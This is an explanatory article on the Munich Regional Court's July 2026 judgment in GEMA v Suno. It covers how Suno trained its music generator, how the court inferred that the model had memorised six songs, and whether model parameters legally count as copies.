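# GEMA v Suno: the Munich copyright ruling of July 2026 on training a music AI

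## The parties, the songs and the path to judgment

GEMA v Suno is a German copyright case about an AI music generator, a program that turns a written request into a finished song. On 31 July 2026 the Munich Regional Court I (Landgericht München I) held that Suno, the US company behind the generator, had infringed the copyright in six well-known songs. It found four infringements: Suno had copied the songs in the United States to train its model, stored them in the trained model on German servers, offered that model to users in Germany, and generated new recordings in which the songs were recognisable. The claimant was GEMA, the German society that licenses music for composers, lyricists and music publishers. GEMA called the ruling the first decision by a European court on AI training in the United States in its press release, *Court rules in favour of music creators*. The case number is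 42 O 763/25, and German lawyers cite the judgment as LG München I (2026). The written reasons fill 137 pages, according to *KI-Flash* (2026), a note on the case by the law firm SKW Schwarz.

### GEMA and the rights it enforces

A collecting society licenses music for many composers at once, because a composer cannot bargain individually with every radio station, bar and concert promoter that uses a song. Its members transfer rights in their works to the society, which pays them the licence income after deducting its costs. At paragraph 127, LG München I defines collecting societies as organisations whose sole purpose is to exercise copyright and related rights collectively for several rightholders. A separate statute, the Collecting Societies Act (VGG), governs them.

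GEMA had 103,094 members in 2025 and also represents more than two million rightholders worldwide. It took in about €1.34 billion in 2025 and had €1.15 billion to distribute after costs of 14.1%. Live performance brought in €530 million from some 870,000 licensed events, according to GEMA's *total income* page.

GEMA's members hold rights in compositions, which are distinct from recordings of them. A composition is the musical work itself, meaning its melody, harmony, rhythm and arrangement, and the right in it first belongs to the person who wrote it. A sound recording captures one particular performance, and the separate right in it, under section 85 of the German Copyright Act (UrhG), usually belongs to a record label. Kristina Bach, for example, wrote "Atemlos durch die Nacht", and Helene Fischer made it famous. A wedding band that plays the song uses Bach's composition but not Fischer's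 recording. Performers and producers have their own German collecting society, GVL, which had revenue of €257.9 million in 2025, according to its *Statement from the General Management on the year 2025*.

A music generator can produce new sound that carries an existing tune. Copying an audio file for training, however, copies both the composition and the recording. GEMA sued only over the compositions. It made no claim over the lyrics, and it submitted the recordings to the court only to illustrate the music (paragraphs 143 and 144). GEMA's earlier suit against OpenAI, which it won before the same chamber in November 2025, concerned lyrics.

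### The six songs

The published judgment uses only initials for some of the writers. King (2026) gives their full names in a report on the ruling for the trade publication JUVE Patent.

| Song | Writers | Best-known performer | What GEMA sought |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Atemlos durch die Nacht" | Kristina Bach | Helene Fischer | Injunction, information, damages |
| "Daddy Cool" | Frank Farian | Boney M. | Injunction, information, damages |
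| "Rasputin" | Frank Farian, Fred Jay, George Reyam | Boney M. | Injunction, information, damages |
| "Big in Japan" | Marian Gold, Bernhard Lloyd, Frank Mertens | Alphaville | Injunction only |
| "Forever Young" | Marian Gold, Bernhard Lloyd, Frank Mertens | Alphaville | Injunction only |
| "Mambo No. 5 (A Little Bit Of...)", refrain only | David Lubega, Christian Pletschacher | Lou Bega (Lubega's stage name) | Injunction, information, damages |

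"Mambo No. 5" is a special case because Lubega and Pletschacher built their song on an older instrumental by the bandleader Pérez Prado. GEMA relied only on the two men's copyright as arrangers in the refrain they composed themselves, so it did not need to trace the rights back to the original author.

Between September 2024 and October 2025 the writers and publishers signed supplementary agreements giving GEMA the exclusive right to use their music in AI systems, including for training and in outputs. Farian's daughter and his former manager signed for him, and Jay's son signed for his father. Mertens, who wrote the two Alphaville songs with Gold and Lloyd, did not sign. Suno argued that this made the agreements for both songs void, since co-authors can exploit a joint work only together. The court agreed that Gold and Lloyd could not grant exclusive rights without Mertens (paragraph 169).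 But German law lets any one co-author go to court to stop an infringement, and the court read the agreements as at least authorising GEMA to do that on behalf of Gold and Lloyd. This is why the claim for these two songs was for an injunction alone.

Suno also challenged GEMA's standing more broadly. It argued that GEMA had passed its online rights in Europe to International Copyright Enterprise, a joint licensing body, and its US rights to the Harry Fox Agency, an American licensing agency. GEMA denied both, and the court upheld its claims despite Suno's objections.

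### How Suno built and runs the generator

Suno comes from Cambridge, Massachusetts, and released a first test version in July 2023. The suit concerns versions 3.5 and 4. A German judgment sets out the uncontested facts before each side's assertions. The description of the generator, at paragraphs 9 to 28, is in the uncontested part, so it carries more weight than an allegation by GEMA would. The law firm Härting (2026), which followed the hearing, noted that both parties agreed on the central fact that Suno had trained its generator on all six songs.

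Suno's training data included millions of complete recordings and descriptive information about them. It needed whole recordings because excerpts do not show how a musical form unfolds over several minutes. Suno took the six songs from YouTube, by its own account between the first half of 2023 and the first half of 2024.

YouTube lets people stream music free of charge but tries to stop them from keeping it. Each audio or video file has a visible address for the page where it plays and a hidden one for the place where it is stored. YouTube generates the hidden address with a complex, frequently changing algorithm called the rolling cipher. Stream-ripping means making a permanent download despite such a measure, which Suno did by circumventing the cipher.

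Suno then gathered the title, genre, lyrics and similar details of each song from freely accessible websites, and joined them to the audio in what the judgment calls "bundles". It converted and reformatted the material, made spectrograms (images of the frequencies in a sound over time), divided the data into sets for training, validation and testing, and kept backups. One download thus led to a series of copies, all in the United States.

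Next, Suno turned the bundles into tokens, which are small numerical units. For audio, the software cuts the signal into segments of about 10 to 50 milliseconds, so a three-minute song yields between 3,600 and 18,000 of them. An audio token encodes properties of its segment, such as loudness, timbre, brightness and whether a voice is present. This stage deliberately removes some detail through quantisation, which replaces fine gradations with a limited set of values. The software then converts the tokens into vectors, longer lists of numbers that also capture how close tokens are in meaning.

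The vectors are used to adjust the model's parameters, the numbers that determine what it generates. The parameters are random at first. Over many training cycles, in billions of small calculations, Suno's software changed them until the model could, for instance, relate certain words to certain sounds. The finished model does not contain the original audio files, and GEMA did not say it did. The parties disagreed about whether the parameters contain the songs in some other form.

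Suno's system combines two kinds of model. One is a transformer, the type of neural network that also underlies chatbots, which builds a sequence by predicting one token after another. For every token that could come next, the network computes an activation, a number that is higher the better the token fits. A formula called softmax turns these activations into probabilities. If z₁, z₂ and so on are the activations, the probability of token i is

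pᵢ = e^(zᵢ) / (e^(z₁) + e^(z₂) + … + e^(zₙ)).

With only three candidates and activations of 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities are about 67%, 24% and 9%. The same parameters, internal state and input always give the same probabilities. Chance can enter only when the system picks a token. If it always picks the most likely one, the result is the same every time. If it draws according to the probabilities, it picks the first candidate about two times in three, and the song can turn out differently on each attempt.

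The other model is a diffusion model, which works by removing noise. Suno adds artificial noise to recordings and trains the model on them until it can distinguish the noise from the music. In use, the model estimates how much of its input is noise, subtracts part of that estimate, and repeats the process on the cleaner result until no relevant noise remains. The estimate is also deterministic. In diffusion models generally, variety comes largely from the random noise used to start generation.

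A user types in lyrics or a description, chooses a style and a title, and within seconds receives two recordings to play, share or download. To keep waiting times short, Suno uses an outside provider with servers close to users around the world. For users in Germany, the model is on servers in Germany, so German law applied to the storage of the songs.

Anyone who registers with Suno can make ten songs a day for free, for non-commercial use. At the prices in the judgment, $10 a month buys 500 songs and $30 buys 2,000, with permission to use them commercially. More than 10 million people had used the service by May 2024, and investors valued the company at $2.45 billion in November 2025. Music Business Worldwide's *GEMA vs. Suno* (2026) reports that by early 2026 Suno claimed over 100 million users, 2 million paying subscribers and $300 million in annual recurring revenue. Users were making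 roughly 7 million songs a day by the time of the ruling, according to DW's *German court rules that AI music firm violated copyrights* (2026).

GEMA collected its evidence through the ordinary user interface. Its staff and lawyers entered the original lyrics of each song, its title and a style ("Schlager" for "Atemlos", "Latino Pop" for "Mambo No. 5"), but gave no instructions on melody, harmony, rhythm or arrangement. They submitted 338 such prompts, of which 176 were for "Atemlos", 124 for "Big in Japan" and between 4 and 14 for each of the others. GEMA said it chose the output for each song that showed the infringement most strikingly.

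### From warning letter to judgment

On 17 January 2025 GEMA's lawyers sent Suno a formal warning letter, the usual step before a German copyright suit, and GEMA filed its claim on 21 January. According to GEMA, Suno had by then ignored repeated requests to take a licence.

GEMA's original claim did not cover copying for training. GEMA added this on 21 October 2025, nine months into the proceedings and over Suno's objection. The court allowed the addition (paragraph 152) because it avoided a second trial, and because much of what the parties argued about the model and GEMA's rights applied to both the old and new claims. Martin Senftleben, a professor of intellectual property law in Amsterdam, told DW that the suit was novel because GEMA did not focus on the training stage. His description fits the original suit better than the one the court decided, which included the training claim.

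The court had planned to hear the case on 26 January 2026. Before then, Suno asked for the presiding judge to be removed. The motion failed, but the time to appeal its rejection had not yet run out, and the court moved the hearing to 9 March. The lawyer and blogger Henneberg (2026) gives this account in *GEMA VS. THE AI TITANS (SUNO.AI & OPENAI)*, citing a press release from the Bavarian justice ministry. He suspects that Suno wanted a different judge because Elke Schwager, who presided, had already ruled for GEMA against OpenAI. The timing makes that plausible, though Henneberg does not cite the motion itself.

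At the hearing, the chamber questioned a witness and played every original and every disputed output aloud. *Muscles from Munich* (Lutzi, 2026) remarked the next day that the public could thus listen to international hits and their alleged copies in a courtroom. Suno had until 7 April to respond in writing. The court first scheduled its judgment for 12 June, then postponed it to 31 July for internal administrative reasons (Wieduwilt, 2026, *GEMA vs Suno verdict pushed from June to July 31, 2026*).

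GEMA won on all four acts, though not on every legal ground. It had argued primarily that Suno was "making available" the songs, both by offering the model and through the outputs. In copyright law, that means letting people call up a work at a time and place they choose. The court rejected this argument (paragraph 111) but found an infringement of the broader right of communication to the public, which GEMA had pleaded in the alternative. Some summaries do not reflect this distinction. CMS's *GEMA v. Suno* (2026), a law firm's case digest, says the court found that the outputs infringed the making-available right.

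The ruling is a first-instance judgment and can be appealed. King reported that Suno immediately said it would consider doing so. The court applied to each act the law of the country for which GEMA claimed protection, so the judgment rests on both US and German copyright law.

| Act | Place | Law applied | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying the songs for training | United States | US copyright law | Infringement; the fair use defence failed |
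| Storing the songs in the model | Germany | German law: reproduction right | Infringement; the text and data mining exception did not apply |
| Offering the model or the generator to users | Germany | German law: communication to the public | Infringement; the claim of making available failed |
| Generating outputs that contain altered versions of the songs | Germany | German law: reproduction right and communication to the public | Infringement by Suno, not by the user; the claim of making available failed |

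## Memorisation: how the court decided that the songs were in the model

Much of the case depended on whether the parameters of Suno's model contain the six songs. If they did not, Suno had stored nothing on German servers that GEMA could object to, and the outputs would need another explanation. LG München I treated this as a question of fact and settled it before deciding the legal question of whether a song held in parameters is a copy. The court did not appoint an expert. The judges compared the songs with the outputs and inferred from the comparison that the model contained the songs.

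### What counts as memorisation

The court defines memorisation by what the parameters contain after training (paragraph 243). Training ordinarily adjusts the parameters to capture information about the data, such as patterns and correlations. Memorisation occurs when they also take over the content of a training item. The court calls this takeover "complete", by which it means that the parameters contain at least part of the work itself, beyond information about it. The word is confusing because the court adds that the model need not take over the whole item, or take it over exactly.

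A model has memorised part of "Atemlos" if it can produce the particular notes Kristina Bach wrote for the chorus, whereas a model that has learned only that Schlager choruses tend to climb to a high note has learned a pattern.

Regurgitation happens when such material appears in an output, whereas memorisation is a state of the model that exists whether or not anyone prompts it. The court cites *The Files are in the Computer* (2024), an essay by the computer scientist A. Feder Cooper and the law professor James Grimmelmann, which illustrates the difference with Google Books. Google scanned whole books, but it permanently withholds one page in ten from people who search them. The withheld pages are still in the database. Cooper and Grimmelmann explain that a model can likewise hold material that a given way of prompting never brings out.

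Suno proposed a further category, "memorisation effects", for outputs that merely resemble training data, and reserved "regurgitation" for exact copies. It said such effects describe how a model behaves and do not prove that it has memorised anything. GEMA replied that researchers do not use the term. Under Suno's definitions, GEMA could hardly have proved its case, because quantisation removes fine detail from the audio before training begins, so a music generator will rarely return an exact copy. The court saw no reason to demand an exact match, since the lost detail is hard for people to perceive anyway (paragraph 245). It pointed to research on image models, in which researchers accept a very small difference in pixels.

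The court's definition is nevertheless looser than the one in the essay the court cites. For Cooper and Grimmelmann, a model has memorised a training item only if someone could use the model to reconstruct an exact or near-exact copy of a substantial portion of that item. When given the name Ann Graham Lotz, the image generator Stable Diffusion returned a grainy, slightly shifted version of a photograph of her from its training data, which they count as memorisation. Another generator produced a picture of Darth Vader having a bicycle accident in Telford. The character is recognisable, but no such picture existed before, so the model must have combined things it had learned separately. By their definition, then, a recognisable output is not always evidence of memorisation.

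The gap is narrower than it looks in this case because GEMA sued over compositions. A new recording that follows an existing melody almost note for note is a near-exact copy of the composition, though not of the original recording. *Tracing Inputs, Verifying Outputs* (2026), which includes a memorisation audit of a music generator, counts reproductions of either the composition or the recording. The Munich judges found that the outputs for five of the songs took so much of the music that no doubt remained. They were more guarded about "Daddy Cool", where they found the original elements recognisable. The stricter definition therefore fits the other five songs better than it fits "Daddy Cool".

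### From the outputs back to the model

The court's argument, at paragraphs 248 to 258, works by elimination:

1. Suno trained its model on the six songs. This was undisputed.
2. The outputs recognisably contain the songs.
3. The prompts did not dictate the music.
4. Coincidence cannot explain the match.
5. The model must therefore hold the songs.

The first premise spared GEMA a common difficulty, since rightholders seldom know what a developer used for training. If the training data are known, the court considers comparing them with the outputs sufficient to show memorisation, provided that the prompts are simple and open-ended and the outputs complex enough (paragraph 247). If the training data are unknown, the court mentions statistical tests of a model's certainty about a given output, because certainty is high for memorised material.

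Under German civil procedure, judges decide on all the evidence whether they are convinced that an alleged fact is true. To make proof easier, GEMA had also argued for a presumption based on the typical course of events, but Suno denied that experience supported one. The judges said they were convinced and did not rest their finding on the presumption.

Cooper and Grimmelmann show why the third premise matters with a very simple model that returns its prompt as its output. It can produce any newspaper article that the user types in, but it has memorised nothing. Only material in the output that was not in the prompt can be evidence of memorisation. GEMA had supplied the words of each song, so their return in the output was not evidence of memorisation, but it had not supplied the tune. Suno's generator also accepts uploaded recordings, which could have included the tune, but GEMA did not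 use that option.

Paragraph 258 of the judgment mistakenly refers to the lyrics when it rules out chance as the cause of the reproduction. The lyrics were in the prompts, and the suit concerned the music. The wording looks like a leftover from the same chamber's OpenAI judgment, which was about lyrics. The court's reasons in that paragraph, the length and complexity of the pieces and the extent of the match, also apply to the music, and Suno never argued that the match was accidental.

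Suno said that the prompts had narrowed the range of possible results and that the model had then generated the songs from statistically learned patterns. This explanation is harder to dismiss than coincidence, because all generation relies on learned patterns. But Cooper and Grimmelmann point out that a sufficiently detailed set of patterns can describe any work perfectly. The learned patterns could therefore be general features of Schlager songs or the content of one particular song.

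Suno's account of its training came close to the second possibility. In a brief of 13 February 2026, which the court summarises at paragraph 246, Suno said that when training data contains several variations of a work, the model learns especially strong links between the work's title, genre or lyrics and its musical properties, such as key and rhythm. A user who enters those details, particularly rare ones, will tend to get music with similar properties. Suno's examples of these properties did not include melody, but it had still described how a song's lyrics can lead the model to produce that song's music.

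The court also relied on *Bob's Confetti* (Roh, Novack and colleagues, 2025), which found that Suno's model was especially likely to produce music very close to a protected song when the prompt resembled the song's lyrics.

### Whether the choice of outputs inflated the result

Suno accused GEMA of provoking the outputs with thousands of complex prompts over several months. The court called this simply wrong (paragraph 251). GEMA had entered 3,779 prompts, but only 338 concerned the six songs, and for each song it had repeated one identical prompt. The court reasoned that repeating a prompt does not steer the model, because the input and the parameters stay the same, so the probabilities of the possible results do not change. A user steers the model by changing the prompt after each attempt, with hints about what to alter.

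That resolves the question of steering but not the problem of selection, because GEMA, by its own account, filed only the most striking output for each song. Someone who rolls a die 176 times and shows only the best roll has not influenced the die, but that roll is little evidence of what the others were.

A short calculation shows how much this could matter. If each attempt has a probability p of yielding a recognisable version of the song, the probability of at least one success in n independent attempts is

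1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

Researchers use the same formula to measure memorisation. *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (2024), by Jamie Hayes and colleagues, calculates how many attempts it takes before a model will probably output a text, instead of checking whether it does so on one attempt. The table applies the formula to GEMA's prompts and assumes, purely for illustration, that 1% of attempts succeed, because nobody established the real rate.

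| Song | Identical prompts | Chance of at least one recognisable result if 1% of attempts succeed |
|---|---|---|
| "Atemlos durch die Nacht" | 176 | 83% |
| "Big in Japan" | 124 | 71% |
| "Daddy Cool" | 14 | 13% |
| "Forever Young" | 12 | 11% |
| "Rasputin" | 8 | 8% |
| "Mambo No. 5" | 4 | 4% |

If the 1% applied to each of the two recordings a prompt produces, the chance would rise to 97% for "Atemlos" and 8% for "Mambo No. 5".

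For "Atemlos" and "Big in Japan", one striking output could come from a model that hardly ever produces the song. For the other four songs, if each prompt had only a 1% chance of producing a match, the chance of getting at least one match for each of the four would be about 1 in 22,000, which suggests that the real rates were higher. This inference would be weaker if GEMA had tried more songs and picked these six. The court set aside the remaining 3,441 prompts as irrelevant to the case.

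GEMA could have removed much of the uncertainty by filing its other outputs for the six songs. It said that these were infringing too, but it did not file them even after Suno disputed this, and the court held the omission against it on the making-available claim (paragraph 316). The court later refers to a match on "every 4th or 176th" entry (paragraph 394), but these figures are not measured rates, because they assume for the sake of argument that only the filed output was a match.

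A low rate would not refute memorisation, however. Selection undermines the finding only if a model that did *not* contain the song might also produce it occasionally. Suppose, again for illustration, that a melody has 50 notes and that genre conventions are strong enough for such a model to get each note right half the time. The chance of getting all 50 right is about 1 in 10¹⁵. Even with the 352 recordings that 176 prompts yield, it is only about 1 in 3 trillion. But if ten wrong notes still count as a match, the chance over 352 recordings rises to about 1 in 240. Selection is therefore a weak objection when the output closely follows most of a long melody, but it becomes more serious as the resemblance loosens. "Daddy Cool", the loosest match of the six, took at most 14 prompts, which weakens the objection in that case.

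The court's classification of the prompts as simple and open-ended matters throughout the judgment, because the court returns to it when deciding who is responsible for the outputs. In its note on the ruling, *Munich Regional Court Finds Unlicensed AI Music Training Infringing*, the law firm Morrison Foerster expects the classification to be a focal point on appeal.

### Lyrics, storage space and varying results

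Suno argued that lyrics largely determine the music, because the number of syllables, their stresses and the punctuation dictate the rhythm and the contour of the melody. The court accepted only that a stressed syllable usually falls on a stressed beat and that the number of syllables can affect the length of notes (paragraphs 254 and 255). But a text does not determine the pitches, the intervals between them, the metre, the tempo, the key or the chords. The same words can become a slow ballad or a fast dance track. "Amazing Grace", for example, can be sung to the tune of "The House of the Rising Sun". Style labels such as "Schlager" or "Disco" leave just as many musical choices open.

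Suno had a stronger argument in saying that complete lyrics gave the model a great deal of context. GEMA's prompts supplied the same kinds of information that Suno had paired with each song's audio for training. The audit in *Tracing Inputs, Verifying Outputs* similarly reuses the exact inputs that accompanied a training track, because they are the most likely to bring out memorised material. GEMA's method may therefore be a poor measure of how often users who write their own lyrics receive a well-known tune. It is still a fair test of whether the tune is in the model, because a title, a genre and lyrics contain no melody.

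Suno also objected that its parameters could not hold even 1% of the training data, and asked why, if they held a small selection, these six songs should be in it. The court considered both points irrelevant (paragraph 260) because GEMA had never claimed that the model held everything and did not have to explain why it held these songs. The size of the training set also supports the court's view, since Suno trained on millions of recordings and 1% of just one million is 10,000.

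Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues trained hundreds of language models for *How much do language models memorize?* (2025) and estimated that GPT-type models can store about 3.6 bits per parameter. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) puts the range in the literature at 2 to 4 bits. These figures do not carry over directly to a music generator, but they allow a rough comparison. A three-minute MP3 file at 128 kilobits per second has about 23 million bits, which would take up some 6.4 million parameters at 3.6 bits each. Ten thousand such files would need 64 billion, so Suno may well have been right about audio files. But a melody of 300 notes, with 10 bits for the pitch and length of each, needs only 3,000 bits, or fewer than 1,000 parameters. GEMA's claim concerned the compositions, so a lack of space is not a convincing defence.

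The same research gives Suno some support against the broader claim that its model has memorised music wholesale. Morris and colleagues found that models memorise until their capacity is full; as the training set grows beyond that point, they begin to generalise and memorise less. *A Tutorial on Generative Models for Music Audio* (2026) reports that one type of audio model memorises more when its training set is smaller. A model trained on millions of recordings should therefore retain little of the average song. Famous songs are a likely exception, because researchers suspect that repetition in the training data is a main cause of memorisation (paragraph 246), and hits circulate in many copies, live versions and covers. If so, the six songs are poor evidence about obscure ones. Cooper and Grimmelmann warn against summing up a model in one figure, such as "1% memorised", because the result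 varies with the model and the method of measurement.

Suno also argued that its outputs vary because its system selects by probability and is meant to produce creative variety, not replication. The court answered that the core of both models is deterministic (paragraph 259). This is correct but does little to show memorisation, since a model that had memorised nothing would also have a deterministic core. Cooper and Grimmelmann give the better answer that a memorised work is still in the model even if a prompt that can produce it does not do so every time. The parameters determine how probable the song is, and chance affects only which attempt produces it.

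### The refusal to appoint an expert

Suno asked the court to appoint an expert on whether the model contained the songs or parts of them. The court refused (paragraph 261). It said that whether parameters amount to a copy was a question of law, and that no expert was needed to disprove that the model works like a database or returns exact copies, because the judges assumed neither. Suno's central assertion was that outputs cannot prove memorisation, but the court found that Suno had not dealt adequately with the studies GEMA submitted and had offered no plausible other explanation for the outputs. Suno's own expert report contained no facts to support one.

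An expert with access to the model could have told the judges more than they could learn from the outputs. *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) explains how to calculate the probability that a language model will produce a memorised passage by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens at each step, without entering the same prompt hundreds of times. An exact match of tokens would be too strict a test for music, since the same tune can appear in another voice or key, but Hayes and colleagues also describe a version that accepts near matches.

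Other methods compare melodies. *PhraseVAE and PhraseLDM* (2025), a study of a system that generates written music rather than sound, turns each melody into a string of symbols and measures what share of one string would have to change to produce another. If a tenth would have to change, the similarity is 90%. The study treats an output as memorised when it is extremely close to one training melody and noticeably further from the next closest. This test is directly relevant to what Suno says about learned patterns, because a merely typical disco tune should be about equally close to many others. For a hit, the next closest melody may be a cover of the same song, and an expert would first have to remove it from the comparison.

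The strongest test would be to enter GEMA's prompts into a model trained in the same way but without the six songs. If the songs' melodies still appeared, the lyrics and genre in the prompts would explain the match. Otherwise, the explanation would be that the songs were in the training data. Training a second model is expensive, so a cheaper test would be to enter the lyrics of songs that Suno never used in training and see whether the existing model produces their melodies.

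Suno was much better placed than GEMA to run such tests because it has the model and the training data. *A Tutorial on Generative Models for Music Audio* notes that memorisation is measurable but that few developers measure it. The results need not count against the developer. In the audit reported in *Tracing Inputs, Verifying Outputs*, researchers searched the training set for matches to each generated part, and listeners judged the closest ones. They found only one copy for which the system's own record of sources had failed to name the rightholders. A comparable audit of Suno's model would have given the court evidence to compare with its own listening. Without one, the refusal is defensible, but the technical finding rests on six selected outputs and on studies mostly of other models.

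Courts can reach different results on other models and other evidence. Simmons & Simmons' *GEMA v Suno AI* (2026) notes that the English High Court found no memorisation in the image model at issue in Getty Images v Stability AI. The firm expects expert evidence to be critical for developers, and advises rightholders to show that outputs can be repeated without over-engineered prompts.

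## Whether a model's parameters can be a copy of a song

The judges decided that a set of numbers that leads a computer to produce "Atemlos" is a copy of "Atemlos" under section 16 of the German Copyright Act, which gives authors the exclusive right to copy their works (paragraphs 262 to 279). They had to decide this legal question because their factual finding that Suno's model had memorised the six songs did not by itself make Suno liable.

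Whether the parameters contain a copy of a song matters even if the generator never plays anyone that song. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (Lemley and Cooper, 2026) explains why under US law. If the parameters contain a copy of a work, anyone who creates or downloads the model infringes copyright unless they have a defence such as fair use. If the parameters contain only information from which the system can assemble the work on request, the output may infringe, but the model probably does not.

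### How a model trained in America came under German law

Copyright is territorial, so section 16 applies only to copies made in Germany. The model was trained in the United States, but the "edge servers" that deliver it to German users are in Germany (paragraph 239). Loading a model onto a server copies every parameter, so if the parameters contain "Atemlos", each German server holds a copy of the song.

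The court assigns the reproduction in the model to the training phase (paragraph 241), which took place in America, although the act it prohibits in Germany is the storage of the finished model. A company that served German users entirely from American data centres would therefore not commit this act in Germany, though it could still face claims over offering its model and over the outputs.

### The German test for a copy

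Section 16 implements Article 2 of the EU's InfoSoc Directive of 2001, which covers direct and indirect, temporary and permanent reproduction "by any means and in any form". The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) reads this broadly. Digitising a printed book and saving a song as an MP3 file both count as reproduction. Even the fragments of a broadcast that a satellite decoder holds for an instant can count as reproductions.

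Neither the directive nor the CJEU gives a fixed definition of a copy, so the Munich judges took theirs from the Federal Court of Justice (BGH), Germany's highest civil court. In its October 2024 Manhattan Bridge decision, the BGH described a copy as any physical fixation of a work that can make it perceptible to the human senses, directly or indirectly. A photograph on paper does this directly, while a vinyl record does it indirectly because the listener needs a turntable.

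The court therefore had to establish that the songs were physically fixed in the model and that someone could make them perceptible. The German definition is only a working guide, however, because reproduction is a concept of EU law and must have the same meaning in every member state. The court thought that the CJEU had implied the same test in Pelham, its 2019 ruling on a two-second sample from a Kraftwerk track (paragraph 266). If the CJEU adopts a narrower definition for AI models, this part of the judgment will lose its legal basis.

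### Fixation, and the comparison with MP3 and JPEG files

Parameters are data stored on a server, so physical fixation was easy to establish. It was harder to decide whether those data amount to a song, since Suno said that they express only probabilities. The court considered the form of storage irrelevant because the directive is technology-neutral (paragraph 269). It was enough that the statistical information from training enabled the model to generate probable sequences of tokens that recognisably reproduce the song.

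The court compared this with an MP3 file. MP3 software discards the parts of a recording that people can hardly hear, so the file does not contain the full original, but it is still legally a copy. The comparison shows that a copy need not be exact. It works less well for how the song is retrieved. An MP3 decoder follows fixed rules, so the same file produces the same song on every phone. Suno's generator needs a prompt, and the same prompt may produce "Atemlos" once and an unfamiliar Schlager song the next time.

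The contrast is real, but the randomness in such a system can be controlled. LG München I's *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (2025), the chamber's earlier judgment against OpenAI, describes among its undisputed facts how randomness enters a chatbot's answers. The random choices come from a number generator that starts from a value called the seed and always produces the same series of numbers from the same seed. Someone who controls the whole system can therefore, in principle, get the same output every time by fixing the prompt, the settings and the seed, so that the prompt and seed work rather like the address of a file.

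That alone does not prove that the song is in the model. A piano can also produce "Atemlos" on demand, but the pianist supplies every note. With enough seeds to choose from, even a model that had never been trained on the song would eventually produce it, and the information about the melody would then be in the choice of seed.

A calculation can separate the two cases. Picking one result out of N supplies at most log₂ N bits of information. GEMA's choice from its 352 recordings for "Atemlos" therefore supplied at most

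log₂ 352 ≈ 8.5 bits.

The 50-note melody from the earlier example takes 50 bits to identify, because a model without the song would have an even chance of guessing each note. The choice of recording accounts for 8.5 of those bits, and the prompt contained no melody, so more than 40 bits must come from the parameters. When an output follows a melody closely, the parameters therefore serve the same function as an MP3 file, although the playback mechanism is different. The comparison is weaker for outputs that resemble the melody less.

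The court also compared the model to a progressive JPEG file (paragraph 270), which stores a rough version of the whole picture first and then adds layers of detail, so the data for any one part of the picture are scattered through the file. The court took this comparison from a 2023 article by Pesch and Böhme in the German copyright journal GRUR, and used it to answer the objection that training had broken the songs up into parameters. An individual parameter doesn't have to be protected by copyright, any more than an individual byte of a JPEG does.

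The JPEG shows that a copy can be scattered, but all the data in a JPEG belong to one picture, while a parameter in Suno's model contributes to many songs. A compressed archive is a closer parallel. Some archives store a passage that recurs in several files only once, and each file is still in the archive although it shares data with the others. An archive has an index, but nobody has a list of the songs in Suno's model, so it is hard for a developer to know what it has copied. Copying under Article 2 does not depend on the copier's knowledge, however, so the missing index is a practical problem for Suno and a weak legal defence.

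### Cheese, decoders and the missing "parameter player"

Suno's main legal objection came from an expert opinion it had commissioned. According to the opinion, a copy exists only if a particular carrier holds an expression of the work that can be identified precisely and objectively, independently of context. On this view, statistical knowledge spread across a model's parameters is not a finished object of this kind. The requirement of precision comes from CJEU cases such as Levola Hengelo (2018), a Dutch dispute over whether copyright protects the taste of a spreadable cheese. The CJEU ruled that it does not, because taste depends on sensations that vary from person to person.

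The Munich court answered that the CJEU had used this requirement to decide what counts as a *work*, not whether someone had copied one (paragraph 272). The CJEU had also named musical works as sufficiently precise. The judges added, "only in passing", that their case concerned music and not the taste of cheese spread. They read Levola Hengelo correctly, but that reading does not settle where in the model the copy is. On that point, they said that the parameters as a whole contain it. One file can therefore be a copy of "Atemlos", "Rasputin" and every other memorised song at once, and Suno cannot remove one of them the way it would delete a track from a playlist.

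Suno also argued that a court may not use a later output to infer what an earlier system contained. It relied on FAPL v Murphy (2011), a case involving an English pub that showed Premier League football with a foreign decoder card. The CJEU held there that the fragments in a decoder's memory at a given moment can be a copy if together they express the author's own creativity. The Munich court read this as a rule about timing that does not prevent a court from inferring a cause from its effects (paragraph 274). A model's parameters remain in place, unlike the fragments in a decoder's memory, which are continually overwritten.

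On perceptibility, Suno argued that nobody has a "parameter player" that plays parameters as a turntable plays a record. The court saw no need for one (paragraph 277), because listeners have to be able to perceive the song, or part of it, rather than the individual parameters. The generator, an ordinary screen and GEMA's prompts were enough for that. Unlike a turntable, a generator also invents material, such as a new voice or arrangement, but the memorised melody can still be heard in the result.

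Suno's best objection was that a copy requires a stable, addressable state of storage from which anyone can retrieve the work repeatedly and regardless of context. Suno argued that a model only makes certain outputs more probable. The court said that such a state exists and that a person with full access to the parameters can reach it independently of context (paragraph 279). No expert had examined this question, and the court's answer is doubtful. Someone with full access could repeat an output by fixing the random choices, but they would still have to give the model some input, which is a form of context.

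The court's additional argument, that the law does not require repeatable playback at all, is stronger. Article 2 contains no such condition. Section 16(2) UrhG mentions devices for repeated playback, but the German legislature added those words in 1965 to make clear that records and tapes were copies too, not to restrict the right.

The court's treatment of probability is unsatisfying. It said that the likelihood of an output could matter only to the factual question of memorisation. But when it addressed that question, it relied on one output per song and did not ask how often the model produced a match. The frequency on which Suno based its argument therefore played no part in the decision.

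### How easy it must be to get the song out

The court went further than GEMA needed. GEMA had obtained the songs through the ordinary user interface, but the court said that the average user is not the standard (paragraph 278). A copy exists even if making it perceptible takes special knowledge, such as full access to the parameters. The court followed Pesch and Böhme on this point and rejected the view of Raue, who wrote on section 16 in a leading 2025 commentary. It also cited Sesing-Wagenpfeil, who argued in 2024 that a work may have been copied even if it is too hard to access to count as available to the public. This argument has force, since an encrypted hard drive can contain a pirated film that almost nobody can watch.

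Lemley and Cooper expect US courts to set a higher threshold. They think that under current law courts will most likely take a functional approach, in which a model contains a copy of a work only if the work is straightforward to extract in outputs. They consider this result unsatisfactory as policy. Lemley has represented Stability AI, Meta and Anthropic in some of the lawsuits that the article discusses, but he and Cooper state that he had no clients as of July 2026.

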